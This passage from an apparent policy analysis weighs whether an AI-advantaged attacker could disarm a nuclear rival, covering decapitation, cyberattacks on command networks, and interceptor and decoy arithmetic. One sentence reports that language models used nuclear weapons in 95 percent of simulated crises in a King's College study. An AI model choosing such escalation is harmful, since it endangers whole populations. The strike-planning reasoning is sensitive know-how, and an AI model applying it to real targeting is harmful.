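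The probable base of Russia's Burevestnik missile is public knowledge. In the podcast episode *Busting the Burevestnik* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2024), Decker Eveleth explains how he used commercial satellite images to identify the site, which is next to a warhead store. It has nine launch pads, but only four of the nine suspected launcher garages were finished by March 2026. If the missiles stay there, an attacker would have to add only one small site to its target list, and Russia would have to launch them before that site was hit.

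### Weapons that go into orbit

An ordinary intercontinental missile follows an arc that radar can predict. A fractional orbital bombardment system puts its warhead into a low orbit and brings it down before it completes one orbit. The warhead can therefore take the longer route around the Earth and arrive from a direction the defender's radars do not cover. The Soviet Union deployed such a system from 1969 until 1983.

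In July 2021 China tested a fractional orbital missile that carried a hypersonic glider. According to the Pentagon, it flew about 40,000 kilometres in more than 100 minutes and came close to hitting its target. At that speed, a southern route of 28,000 kilometres from China to the United States would take about 70 minutes, more than twice as long as the direct route over the Arctic. The defender might still have less warning, because it might not detect the glider until near the end of its flight.

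The Pentagon said in 2024 that China was probably developing such a system, but there is no public sign that it has deployed one. A single test may not mean that China intends to. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao, 2016) explains that China often develops a military technology mainly to avoid falling behind.

An orbital weapon does little to help a force survive a first strike, because it needs a large rocket that an attacker can destroy in its silo like any other. Its advantage comes after launch, when it avoids some radars and interceptors. Russia's new Sarmat missile can fly over either pole, according to its commander, which would give it much the same advantage without going into orbit. It passed a flight test in May 2026, only its second known success, and no Sarmats were on duty as of March.

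A weapon kept in orbit would already be out of its silo when a first strike came. But the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and a satellite on a known path would be easy to track. The United States has accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Such a weapon could not replace a destroyed missile force, but it could wreck the satellites an attacker needed to track mobile launchers.

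### Weapons put in place before the war

The simplest way to get past missile defences is to have the bomb in the enemy's country already. Albert Einstein raised this idea before the bomb existed, writing to President Roosevelt in 1939 that a single bomb, carried by boat, could destroy a whole port. In 1946 a senator asked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer what instrument could detect an atomic bomb hidden in a city. Oppenheimer answered that it would take a screwdriver, because every crate would have to be opened.

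A nuclear weapon hidden abroad would survive any attack on its owner's territory, and an attacker could not be sure it had found every one. In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a former secretary of Russia's Security Council, claimed that Russia had lost track of dozens of suitcase-sized bombs. The Russian government denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one. There is no public evidence that any state has hidden nuclear weapons in another country.

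States have good reasons not to hide nuclear bombs in foreign warehouses. Wohlstetter's first requirement for a retaliatory weapon was that it operate safely in peacetime, and a hidden bomb would sit outside its owner's guarded bases for years. The discovery of even one might start the war it was supposed to prevent. The owner would also need a reliable way to send the order to use it, and could not reveal that the weapon existed without setting off a search.

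### How much these weapons add

In theory, Poseidon makes the largest difference. Its carriers, the *Belgorod* and *Khabarovsk*, give an attacker two more submarines to find, though in peacetime both may be in port. If the attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each, the two boats lower its chance of complete success by about a fifth.

Poseidon torpedoes matter more to an attacker that relies on missile defence to stop whatever its first strike misses. Suppose its defences stop 99 percent of warheads. If it misses a Russian missile submarine with 70 warheads, fewer than one gets through on average. If it misses a boat with six Poseidons, its interceptors can't stop any of them. Even if each torpedo had only a 50 percent chance of reaching its target, there would be a 98 percent chance that at least one did. This assumes that the torpedoes fail independently, which is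 generous for a weapon with so few tests, because a flaw in the reactor or the navigation software could stop all six.

Burevestnik adds much less to Russia's ability to retaliate if it remains on a handful of launch pads at a known site, and an orbital weapon adds little unless Russia can launch it before its silo is destroyed. Russia's claim to have secured its retaliation with new kinds of weapon is therefore only partly convincing. Nearly all the weapons likely to survive an attack would still be on ordinary submarines and mobile launchers.

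A state also cannot produce this kind of insurance quickly. Russia began building the *Khabarovsk* in 2014 and first took it to sea twelve years later. Pimpale allows an attacker with a large lead in AI two to five years, so a defender that started building only after noticing that lead would probably be too late, as with new missile submarines.

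## Cutting the link between leaders and weapons

Decapitation means preventing retaliation by killing the leaders who could order it or cutting their links to the weapons. A missile that survives a first strike does no harm if its crew never receives an order to fire it. Unlike the other parts of a disarming strike, decapitation could therefore stop every weapon at once, including those on submarines the attacker never found.

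The earlier strike on 400 launchers destroys each one with 99 percent probability but has only a 1.8 percent chance of leaving no survivors. If the attacker also had a 50 percent chance of blocking launch orders to the whole force, its chance of escaping retaliation would rise to about 51 percent. The gain is this large because blocking the orders would stop all the surviving launchers at once. If each launcher instead had an independent 50 percent chance of missing the order, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation would be only about 13 percent.

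### What an attacker would have to cut

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, sensors and links that detects an attack, lets leaders decide on a response and carries their orders to the forces. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan.

*On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists (Hays 2026), describes the network that links American leaders to their nuclear weapons. Satellites and radars warn of an attack. Only the president can order a nuclear response, and a military aide with war plans and communications equipment is always nearby. The president can give the order from a bunker under the White House, from Air Force One or from an E-4B, a Boeing 747 converted into a flying command post. The Pentagon's command centre then turns the order into a short encrypted message and sends it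 by several routes at once.

| | Usual routes | If the ground centres are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | Ground links, radio and satellites to the launch crews | Crews aboard an E-6B aircraft can launch the missiles themselves |
| Submarines | Very low frequency radio, which penetrates seawater, and satellites | An E-6B can transmit through a long wire trailing behind it |
| Bombers | Radio and satellites | Airborne command posts can relay the order |

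The network has obvious weak points. Many of its main centres are around Washington and Colorado Springs. In 2017 John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, called the large warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The command aircraft need runways and refuelling tankers.

In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase that can send a permission code. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that the missile forces need the code from at least two of the three. The rule guards against one reckless leader, but losing two of these people could halt the normal procedure, which gives Russia a strong reason to want a backup.

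### Bunkers, aircraft and successors

The oldest defence is to put command centres underground. The United States has backup centres inside mountains in Pennsylvania and Colorado, and the central post of Russia's missile forces is 30 metres down. But an attacker can find a fixed bunker and aim several accurate warheads at it, just as with a silo.

Aircraft are harder to target once they are flying. During the Cold War, US Strategic Air Command always had a command plane in the air, in a mission called Looking Glass. Today, if the ground centres fail, a general or admiral aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified rules.

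A successor can replace a dead president only if the successor is alive, in contact and able to prove their identity. In the late 1970s Zbigniew Brzezinski ran surprise evacuations of the White House for President Carter, and Hays writes that they exposed the weakness of the arrangements.

Leaders can delegate launch authority in advance so that killing them would not prevent retaliation. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did so for various circumstances, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). But delegation also means more people could start a war by mistake or without permission. Electronic locks on most American nuclear weapons reduce that risk by requiring a code. The locks could also help an attacker, because a crew cut off from whoever holds the code might be unable to use a working weapon.

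Britain has a simpler method. Each new prime minister writes letters of last resort to the commanders of its missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and all communications are lost. The letters stay sealed on board, so an attacker cannot know whether they tell the captain to fire. An attacker who killed the whole British government would still have to find the submarine at sea. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

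### Russia's Perimeter system

Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand" in the West, is a backup meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack destroys Russia's leaders and normal command network. Much of what people write about it is inference or rumour.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Perimeter entered service in 1986 | The Russian defence ministry's website, according to Ryabikhin |
| It was still on duty in 2011 | A newspaper interview with the commander of Russia's missile forces |
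| Special missiles broadcast the launch order to surviving forces as they fly | Many unofficial accounts, with no official description |
| Sensors look for radiation, tremors and changes in air pressure | Unofficial accounts |
| Officers in a bunker make the final decision | Most accounts, though some describe a more automatic system |
| Artificial intelligence software runs it | An unconfirmed report |

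Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and even whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In one of the most detailed accounts, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, the journalist David Hoffman says that officers in a deep bunker could launch the command missiles only if three conditions held: the leadership had given permission in advance, instruments had detected nuclear explosions on the ground, and all communications were dead.

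If Hoffman is right, Perimeter is much more useful in a crisis than against a surprise attack, because leaders who expect no attack may not have given permission. Cutting communications could backfire, because an attacker who broke every link to Moscow would meet one of Perimeter's conditions for launch.

### Was command the weakest point?

The political scientist John Steinbruner thought American strategists of the early 1980s were worrying about the wrong target when they argued about whether their silos could survive a Soviet attack. In *Nuclear Decapitation* (1981) he estimated that 50 nuclear weapons would probably be enough to end any coherent direction of American forces, far fewer than the 2,000 needed to put two on each of 1,000 silos. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, made the case at length in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), arguing that analysts had compared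 weapons and neglected the network that controlled them. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defence secretary, examined the weaknesses of the communication links in *Managing Nuclear Operations* (1987).

Their evidence showed that an attack could wreck central control, but this would not guarantee that nobody retaliated. Steinbruner himself accepted that individual bomber crews, submarine officers and missile crews might still do great damage. Uncoordinated retaliation could be almost as bad for the attacker as an organised response, and there might be nobody left with the authority to stop it.

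The attacker also cannot know which fallback will work. Suppose the victim has five, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of disabling each. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one works. Fallbacks that share a radio system or a power supply could fail together, which would help the attacker. But many of the rules for succession and delegation are secret, so the attacker may not know how many fallbacks there are.

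### A first strike on paper

Hays follows the American network through an imagined crisis. Russia and NATO have stopped talking after months of cyberattacks. Some of the attacks mapped weaknesses in NC3 and were meant to corrupt the data used to train AI. Russia disperses its mobile missiles. American satellites then pick up ambiguous heat signatures, and a radar in Alaska detects unusual reflections over the Arctic.

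Officers hold conferences over secure lines, first to assess the warning, then to advise the president and finally to send any order. After the strike, the survivors must find out which forces remain and stay in contact with them, perhaps for a long time.

The scenario shows how many things have to work in sequence. It is much less useful for judging whether decapitation would succeed, because it gives no probabilities and does not trace particular losses to their final effects. It also begins with the United States already alarmed. A surprise attack would give leaders less chance to leave Washington and command aircraft less chance to take off.

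### Cyberattack and advanced AI

AI has become very good at finding flaws in software. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Governments are also willing to use cyberattacks in military operations. The United States has acknowledged using them in operations against Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

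A nuclear command network is a harder target than a browser, partly because its owner can isolate it from the internet. Isolated systems can still be attacked. The American and Israeli computer worm Stuxnet reached Iran's isolated enrichment plant at Natanz and damaged centrifuges there. But Stuxnet could do its damage over months, and it was useful even though most of the centrifuges survived. An attack on nuclear command has to block every route that could carry a launch order, and do so within minutes.

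Old analogue equipment is also less exposed to some modern attacks, Hays explains, but the danger is growing where the United States connects it to new digital parts. An AI system that finds flaws by reading code would need the code for these networks, which is secret. Spies might steal some of it, but the attacker would still have to get its own software into the right machines and keep it hidden until the strike.

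The defender can use the same tools to find and repair flaws first. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is bringing AI into NC3 cybersecurity, although nuclear operations are not a priority in its wider use of AI. A defender that installs repairs slowly would gain less from these tools, and military networks often take years to update.

The attacker's hardest problem is that it cannot rehearse the attack. Shanahan says that no current model or simulation can capture the whole American network in a real crisis. If the network's owners cannot simulate it, an attacker with incomplete plans of it will find it even harder. Testing an attack on the live network could reveal the flaw it exploits, which the defender would then fix. If the plan depends on 20 separate intrusions, each with a 95 percent chance of still working on the day, the chance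 that all 20 work is about 36 percent. More capable AI could raise each chance, but the attacker would have little evidence that its estimates of those chances were right.

Tampering could also cause the launch that the attacker wants to prevent. A training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of a Soviet attack, and both times the United States raised the alert level of some forces. An intrusion that went wrong might have a similar effect just before the strike.

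There is some evidence that governments would be tempted to attack anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which military officers, officials and academics could exploit a flaw in the opponent's nuclear command network, and many did. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit also launched a nuclear attack.

### Delaying an order or preventing it

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that an attacker may need only to delay the order, not block it for good. How much a delay helps depends on the weapon.

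A 30-minute delay could be decisive against silos, since warheads already on their way would land before the missiles left. The same delay would help against mobile launchers if the attacker could still track them and had warheads in reserve. Even a week's delay would give the attacker only about a one in 78,000 chance of finding all five submarines in Stefanick's search.

An attacker that can delay the launch order therefore does not need to defeat launch on warning, but it still needs to find the submarines. Only silencing the network permanently would remove that need. This is much harder than disrupting it once, because the attacker has to stop the survivors from repairing a transmitter, flying another aircraft or finding a successor for as long as any submarine can stay at sea. Even permanent silence might not be enough where captains carry letters of last resort.

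### Automated retaliation and accidental war

A state that fears decapitation can let a machine order the response. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for the United States to build its own dead hand (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). Schwartz and Horowitz point out that Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand, was defensive, and warn that a state could also use automation to support aggression.

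Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026) tested this idea with an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Russia threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Vladimir Putin controls the launch, and in the other a computer launches automatically. In the first survey, 800 members of the British public rated a Russian nuclear attack about 12 percentage points more likely when the threat was automated. The share strongly opposed to crossing Russia's red line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent.

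The results for 117 British members of parliament were weaker. They put the chance that each threat would be carried out at roughly 39 percent. But support for crossing the red line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine.

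These surveys are only indirect evidence about a disarming strike. A threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia is hard to believe, so automation could make it more credible. A threat to retaliate after a massive nuclear attack is already believable, and automation mainly provides a way to carry it out if the leaders are dead.

Automation increases the risk of launching by mistake. During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. A fully automatic system would have had no officer to make that judgment. Even if a person stays in charge, that person may trust the machine too much. Engineers must also train warning software on simulations because they have no real nuclear attacks to use. Language models may be a particularly poor choice. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that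 they used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises in a King's College London study, though simulations are weak evidence about a real command system.

The danger depends a lot on what triggers the launch. A machine that fires on warning could start a war over a sensor fault. A system like the one Hoffman describes is much safer because it waits for explosions, loss of contact and a human decision. It might also reduce the pressure on leaders to launch on warning, since they would know that retaliation could follow their deaths.

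China, France, Britain and the United States have each made some commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls such commitments necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed what human control means or how to hold anyone to it. Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with automation when they are confident they can retaliate. An attacker that got better at cutting command links could therefore push its opponent to automate retaliation further, which would make an accident or a failed first strike more likely to end in nuclear war.

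## Intercepting the missiles that survive

A missile defence that would be hopeless against 1,800 warheads might cope with 20 left over from a first strike. This is the main argument that an imperfect strike might be good enough.

The surviving missiles may also be fired at irregular intervals, because their crews have lost contact with each other and with their commanders. Strategists call this a ragged retaliation. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) lists it among the smaller attacks that some experts want the United States to defend against. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), which Lamb and Grego also led, helps explain why the timing matters. A defender needs ten times as many interceptors in orbit against ten missiles fired together as against one. But the satellites keep moving, and new ones arrive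 overhead within about 200 seconds, so the defender could deal with missiles fired at least that far apart one at a time.

The crew of a surviving submarine can fire all of its missiles within minutes. A Russian submarine carries 16, according to Lamb and Grego.

### Boost, midcourse and terminal phases

A defender can try to stop a long-range missile in any of three phases of its flight. The times below come from the American Physical Society.

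| Phase | Time available | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the rocket burns | three to five minutes | getting an interceptor there in time |
| Midcourse, coasting through space | 20 to 30 minutes | telling warheads from decoys and debris |
| Terminal, falling through the air | about a minute or less | each site protects only a small area |

A burning rocket is easy to see, and one hit can stop all its warheads. But an interceptor based on land, at sea or on an aircraft would typically have to start within about 500 kilometres of the point where it hits the missile. Many silos in Russia and China are too far inland for that, so planners look to interceptors based in orbit. Even a hit may not destroy the warheads, which could fly on and explode short of their targets.

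The midcourse phase allows the most time for interception. But space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon of aluminised plastic follows the same path as a heavy warhead, as do spent rocket stages and scraps of insulation.

Air strips the decoy balloons away when the warhead re-enters, but only in the last ten seconds or so of flight, so a terminal interceptor has to be close to the city or command post it protects. Covering a whole country would take a great many sites.

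### The American record

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system deployed to defend the continental United States against intercontinental missiles. It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. The American Physical Society counts 20 intercept tests since 1999, 11 of them successful. That is 55 percent, the success rate Pimpale uses. Even if the tests were a fair sample, there are so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 77 percent.

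The intercept tests probably overstate how well the interceptors would perform in a real attack, because the testers arranged them to succeed. In every successful test, they chose a time when the sun would light up the target against a dark sky. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use that difference to pick out the warhead. Only two tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and none involved several missiles attacking at once. The testers have reason to make the tests easy, since each one costs $200 million to $300 million and a public failure might encourage an enemy.

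Some evidence is more favourable. The interceptors carry three types of kill vehicle (the part that hits the warhead) with different success rates, so the best type may succeed more than 55 percent of the time. The Pentagon's testing office concluded that the system can defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. In April 2024, Israel, the United States and their partners seem to have stopped 60 to 80 percent of the roughly 60 Iranian ballistic missiles that did not fail on their own. But those missiles were less than half as fast as an intercontinental warhead, and Iran had given advance warning.

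The United States plans to add 21 interceptors of a new design from about 2028, each with several kill vehicles. In a 2020 test, its ship-based SM-3 Block IIA interceptor hit a target of intercontinental range, and the navy could eventually have hundreds of these. The American Physical Society points out that the combined stock would then far outnumber the Chinese missiles expected to survive an American first strike, which gives China a reason to build more missiles.

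### Twenty warheads

Suppose that 20 warheads survive and that each interceptor independently has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. If the defender fires *n* interceptors at each warhead, then:

chance that none gets through = (1 − 0.5ⁿ)²⁰

| Interceptors per warhead | Total | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 80 | 28% |
| 6 | 120 | 73% |
| 7 | 140 | 85% |
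| 8 | 160 | 92% |

A 90 percent chance of stopping all 20 warheads therefore requires eight interceptors for each, or 160 in total. With the present 44, most warheads would face only two interceptors, and four or five warheads would get through on average.

The defender could save interceptors by firing some, checking the result and firing again only at the warheads that remain. If it fired four at each warhead and then four more at each warhead that survived, it would use about 85 interceptors on average for the same 92 percent. But the United States has never tested its ground-based system this way, and the sensors may not show whether an interceptor hit a warhead or a piece of the rocket.

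The table also depends on the interceptors failing independently. If there is a 10 percent chance that all of them share a disabling flaw, no number of interceptors can raise the defender's chance of success above 90 percent.

### Ten decoys for every warhead

If each warhead travels with ten decoys that the defender cannot tell from the real thing, the defender faces 220 objects instead of 20 and needs 1,760 interceptors to fire eight at each. If it has only the original 160 and spreads them evenly, about 13 of the 20 warheads get through on average, and about 18 get through if it has only 44 interceptors.

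Telling warheads from decoys is called discrimination. One method is to look for an object with the expected size, temperature and motion. The missiles' owner can defeat this by making the decoys all different, or by putting the warhead inside a balloon like the empty ones used as decoys. The kill vehicle first detects the objects as points of light about a minute before impact, and it can make out their shapes only in the last few seconds.

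Nobody outside the Russian and Chinese governments knows how good their decoys are, and they may work less well than their designers hope. But an attacker planning a disarming strike would need to be sure that its defenses could tell warheads from decoys. The American Physical Society was pessimistic about doing this even against North Korean missiles, and Russia and China have been working on countermeasures for decades longer than North Korea.

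The victim could also use one of its 20 warheads to blind the defence's radars. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, and the main American tracking radars could not follow objects inside or behind it. This takes some coordination, which a disorganised retaliation may lack.

### Why space-based interceptors need a large constellation

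An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every hour and a half and spends nearly all that time too far from any given silo to intercept a missile launched from it. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) calculates the absentee ratio, the number of interceptors that must be in orbit for each one within reach.

Take China's Hami silo field, which has 110 silos. Its missiles probably burn for about 190 seconds. If the defender needs 30 seconds to detect a launch and release an interceptor, 160 seconds remain. At four kilometres a second, the interceptor can travel 640 kilometres in that time. Adding 25 kilometres for the radius of the field gives a circle of about 1.4 million square kilometres. The satellites have to cover the whole band of the Earth between Hami's latitude and the same latitude in the south, which is about 248 times as large. So:

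interceptors in orbit = 248 × number of missiles launched together

Stopping all 110 missiles would take about 27,000 interceptor satellites, with only one shot at each missile. If a first strike had left ten missiles, it would take about 2,500. One surviving submarine could be harder to counter than those ten silos. By the same formula, if it fired 16 similar missiles from the Arctic at 75 degrees north, stopping them would take about 6,100 satellites, partly because the satellites would have to cover more of the Earth.

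The time available for interception matters even more than the number of missiles, because an interceptor with half the time can cover only a quarter of the area. If China's missiles burned for 100 seconds instead of 190, the defense would need about 130,000 interceptors instead of 27,000. Lair and colleagues cite an estimate that a missile with the shorter burn would be only 5 percent heavier, though China would have to build it before the attack.

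The American Physical Society finds that stopping a single solid-fuel North Korean missile would require at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit, and stopping a salvo of ten about 16,000. Giving commanders 30 seconds to decide whether to fire raises the second figure to 36,000. Lair and colleagues get lower numbers, partly because they assume that an interceptor reaches full speed instantly.

### Golden Dome

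In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space. Most of the design is secret. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, or CBO, estimated that a system matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* lists the main parts of the design that CBO assumed:

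- 7,800 satellites, able to engage ten missiles launched at nearly the same time
- three ground-based sites with 60 interceptors each
- four sites with 48 SM-3 Block IIA interceptors each
- a further layer of regional defences

The ground-based and SM-3 sites would have a total of 372 interceptors. That is more than twice the 160 needed for 20 warheads without decoys, but about a fifth of the 1,760 needed for 20 warheads with decoys. Leaving out the satellites would cut the cost to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026). The Pentagon's own estimate for Golden Dome is $185 billion, as *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports, but the two estimates may not be for the same system.

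The space layer does not exist yet. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* mentions $3.2 billion in contracts for it in April 2026. Aviation Week reported that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told Congress the same month that if intercepting missiles from space in the boost phase is "not affordable and scalable, we will not produce it". Lamb and Grego write that the programme will first concentrate on protecting American leaders from a missile strike and the country from an emerging missile state. Stopping a full Russian or Chinese attack would require far more, but a depleted, uncoordinated retaliation after a first strike might be about as large as an attack by an emerging missile state.

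### Would 100,000 interceptors be enough?

Pimpale's scheme would put 100,000 interceptors in orbit, roughly 13 times as many as CBO's design. Suppose ten missiles survive and launch together, and each interceptor works half the time. The attacker then needs seven interceptors within reach of each missile for a 92 percent chance of stopping all ten. The table shows how many would have to be in orbit, assuming CBO's figure allows one interceptor per missile.

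| Estimate | In orbit for each one in reach | In orbit to stop ten missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lair and colleagues, Chinese silo missiles | 248 | about 17,000 |
| CBO | 780 | about 55,000 |
| American Physical Society, solid-fuel missile, automatic firing | 1,600 | 112,000 |
| The same with 30 seconds to decide | 3,600 | 252,000 |

Pimpale's number is therefore reasonable for about ten surviving missiles. It would not be nearly enough for a hundred, except perhaps on the most favourable estimate, so the attacker would still need a very good first strike.

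It is less clear whether anyone could afford this. Lair and colleagues assume that each interceptor costs $1.3 million, which they call the extreme low end, and about $3 million to launch. At those prices, 100,000 interceptors would cost about $430 billion, plus $86 billion a year to replace satellites that fall out of orbit after about five years. Putting them in orbit would take about 4,100 launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. Even if AI made the interceptors free, launching them would still cost about $300 billion, so cheaper rockets would reduce the total more than cheaper interceptors would.

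### What AI could improve

AI may help most with telling warheads from decoys. Software could combine radar and infrared observations over many minutes and notice small differences in how objects cool or tumble. If it dismissed nine decoys in ten, the defender would need 320 interceptors instead of 1,760. But it must almost never mistake a warhead for a decoy. Even if it recognised each warhead 99 percent of the time, the chance of stopping all 20 would fall from 92 to about 76 percent. Developers would also have few examples of the enemy's real decoys to train the software on.

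AI could also speed up battle management, which means tracking the missiles and assigning interceptors to them. Cutting the release time from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the constellation for Hami from about 33,000 to 23,000. However, better software can't remove all of the delay, because clouds can hide a solid-fuel missile for about 30 seconds, until it has climbed to seven kilometres.

A fast automatic system might shoot at a peaceful space launch by mistake. That is a serious objection in peacetime but a weaker one in a first strike, because the attacker chooses when the war starts and could let the system fire at anything launched from the victim's territory.

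Better design can make interceptors cheaper and lighter, but faster interceptors still need more fuel. In the calculations by Lair and colleagues, doubling an interceptor's speed from four to eight kilometres a second cuts the number needed for Hami by about three-quarters, but makes each satellite more than seven times as heavy, so the attacker would have to lift about twice the total mass into orbit. Even with excellent software, most of the satellites will be over the wrong part of the Earth when the missiles launch.

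### Cruise missiles and torpedoes

None of these calculations covers cruise missiles or torpedoes, including Burevestnik and Poseidon. If a single B-52 escaped with 20 cruise missiles, the attacker would need separate defences against them. Trump's order calls for defences against cruise missiles, aircraft and drones, but these defences need their own radars and interceptors near the places they protect, and they would not stop a torpedo.

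## How certain an attacker must be, and what whole-arsenal calculations have found

No attacker could be certain that a first strike would succeed, however good its missiles, sensors and defences. It would have to decide how much retaliation would be unacceptable and how small the chance of suffering it must be. Together, these two judgements form the attacker's confidence threshold. One leader might strike only if the chance of losing even one city were below 1 percent, while another might accept a 10 percent chance of losing one city but almost no chance of losing ten.

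### From 200 warheads to one

Robert McNamara's standard of assured destruction, 200 one-megaton warheads, is at the high extreme. Glaser and Fetter suggest a much lower range for a war between the United States and China, from ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities to 40 megatons on American cities, enough to kill about a fifth of the population. Ten 200-kiloton warheads on the centres of the largest American cities would end nearly all economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of the country's output.

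Glaser and Fetter chose this range to judge when a country already in a nuclear war would be meaningfully better off. They think much less damage would deter a leader from starting a nuclear war. They quote McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who wrote in 1969 that bringing one hydrogen bomb on one city would be "a catastrophic blunder". *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), a debate in letters to the journal *International Security*, includes one in which the political scientist Tom Sauer argues that a single accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough for a second strike.

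The choice of standard can matter more than the quality of the attack. The table assumes that warheads survive and arrive independently of one another.

| Warheads expected to arrive | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | effectively zero |
| 1 | 63% | effectively zero |
| 3 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 54% |

An attack expected to let three warheads through fails 19 times in 20 by Bundy's standard but succeeds 999 times in 1,000 by the ten-city standard.

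### Twenty-four silos left

In 2001 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, simulated an American attack on Russia's nuclear forces. Its study, *Attacking Russia's Nuclear Forces*, describes a strike with up to 1,289 warheads on silos, garrisons, naval bases, airfields, warhead stores, weapons factories and communications. The strike would kill between 8 and 12 million people.

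Russia then had 360 missile silos. NRDC calculated that aiming two warheads at each, 720 in all, would destroy 336 silos and leave 24. Eleven of those 24 held SS-18 missiles, which could carry ten warheads each, so those eleven missiles alone could have launched about 110 warheads. Adding a third, less accurate warhead for every silo, 360 more in all, would destroy only seven more silos.

The first 720 warheads destroyed almost one silo for every two warheads, while the last 360 destroyed one for every 51. The plan aimed a third warhead at every silo, so most of the last 360 fell on silos that the first two had already destroyed. The third warhead had only about a one in three chance of destroying a silo that was still intact.

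NRDC took the strength of the silos from a 1989 NATO handbook, which rated the hardest ones at well over 10,000 psi. If Snyder's much lower estimate is right, fewer silos would have survived, and American warheads have also improved since. But the attack was not a complete disarming strike. NRDC sent 100 warheads against the bases and garrisons of Russia's 360 road-mobile missiles and none against launchers that had already dispersed, which it considered too difficult to target. It also attacked submarines only in port.

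### A surprise attack that left nothing

Five years later, *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (Lieber and Press, 2006) modelled a surprise American attack on all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces. The model assigned the most accurate weapons to the hardest targets and the fastest to the forces that could react soonest. It aimed at least one submarine-launched warhead or stealthy cruise missile at every Russian weapon system, so that Russian leaders would have almost no warning. In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile.

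The result held when they assumed that American weapons were 20 percent less accurate, or only 70 percent reliable, or that Russian silos were 50 percent harder. But they tested each change separately, and Bunn and Tsipis had shown that such errors matter far more in combination.

The model's result also depended heavily on the poor state of Russia's forces at the time. The bombers were at two bases, with their warheads stored elsewhere. The mobile launchers rarely left their garrisons, and Russia's radars had a wide gap facing the Pacific. The nine missile submarines made about two patrols a year in total, compared with 60 in 1990. Rodriguez quotes an estimate that Russian patrols lasted 40 to 60 days, so all nine submarines would have been in port about two-thirds to four-fifths of the time. An attacker could have waited for such a day, provided it could be sure that none was at sea.

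Critics objected to both the inputs and the conclusion. In *Open to question*, Podvig (2006) called some assumptions about Russia's forces questionable and thought those forces were in better shape than the article suggested. Wu objected that Lieber and Press had left out uncertainty by assuming the United States had perfect intelligence. The Pentagon responded in *Nuclear Exchange* (Flory, Payne and colleagues, 2006) that the article contained "so many errors" that the department had to correct the record. Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defense, denied that the United States was deliberately building weapons to attack Russia's forces.

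Lieber and Press replied that an attacker can have a capability without having sought it or admitted to it. Podvig (2006) found this point convincing, although he disagreed with them about Russia. The point does not answer the objection about intelligence, but Lieber and Press had said in the original article that a real attack would involve many uncertainties and that nobody could guarantee success. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), the longer article with the full model, they also limited the claim to peacetime, writing that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal "would still likely fail" (quoted in Lantis and colleagues).

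### Hundreds of survivors, or about fifty

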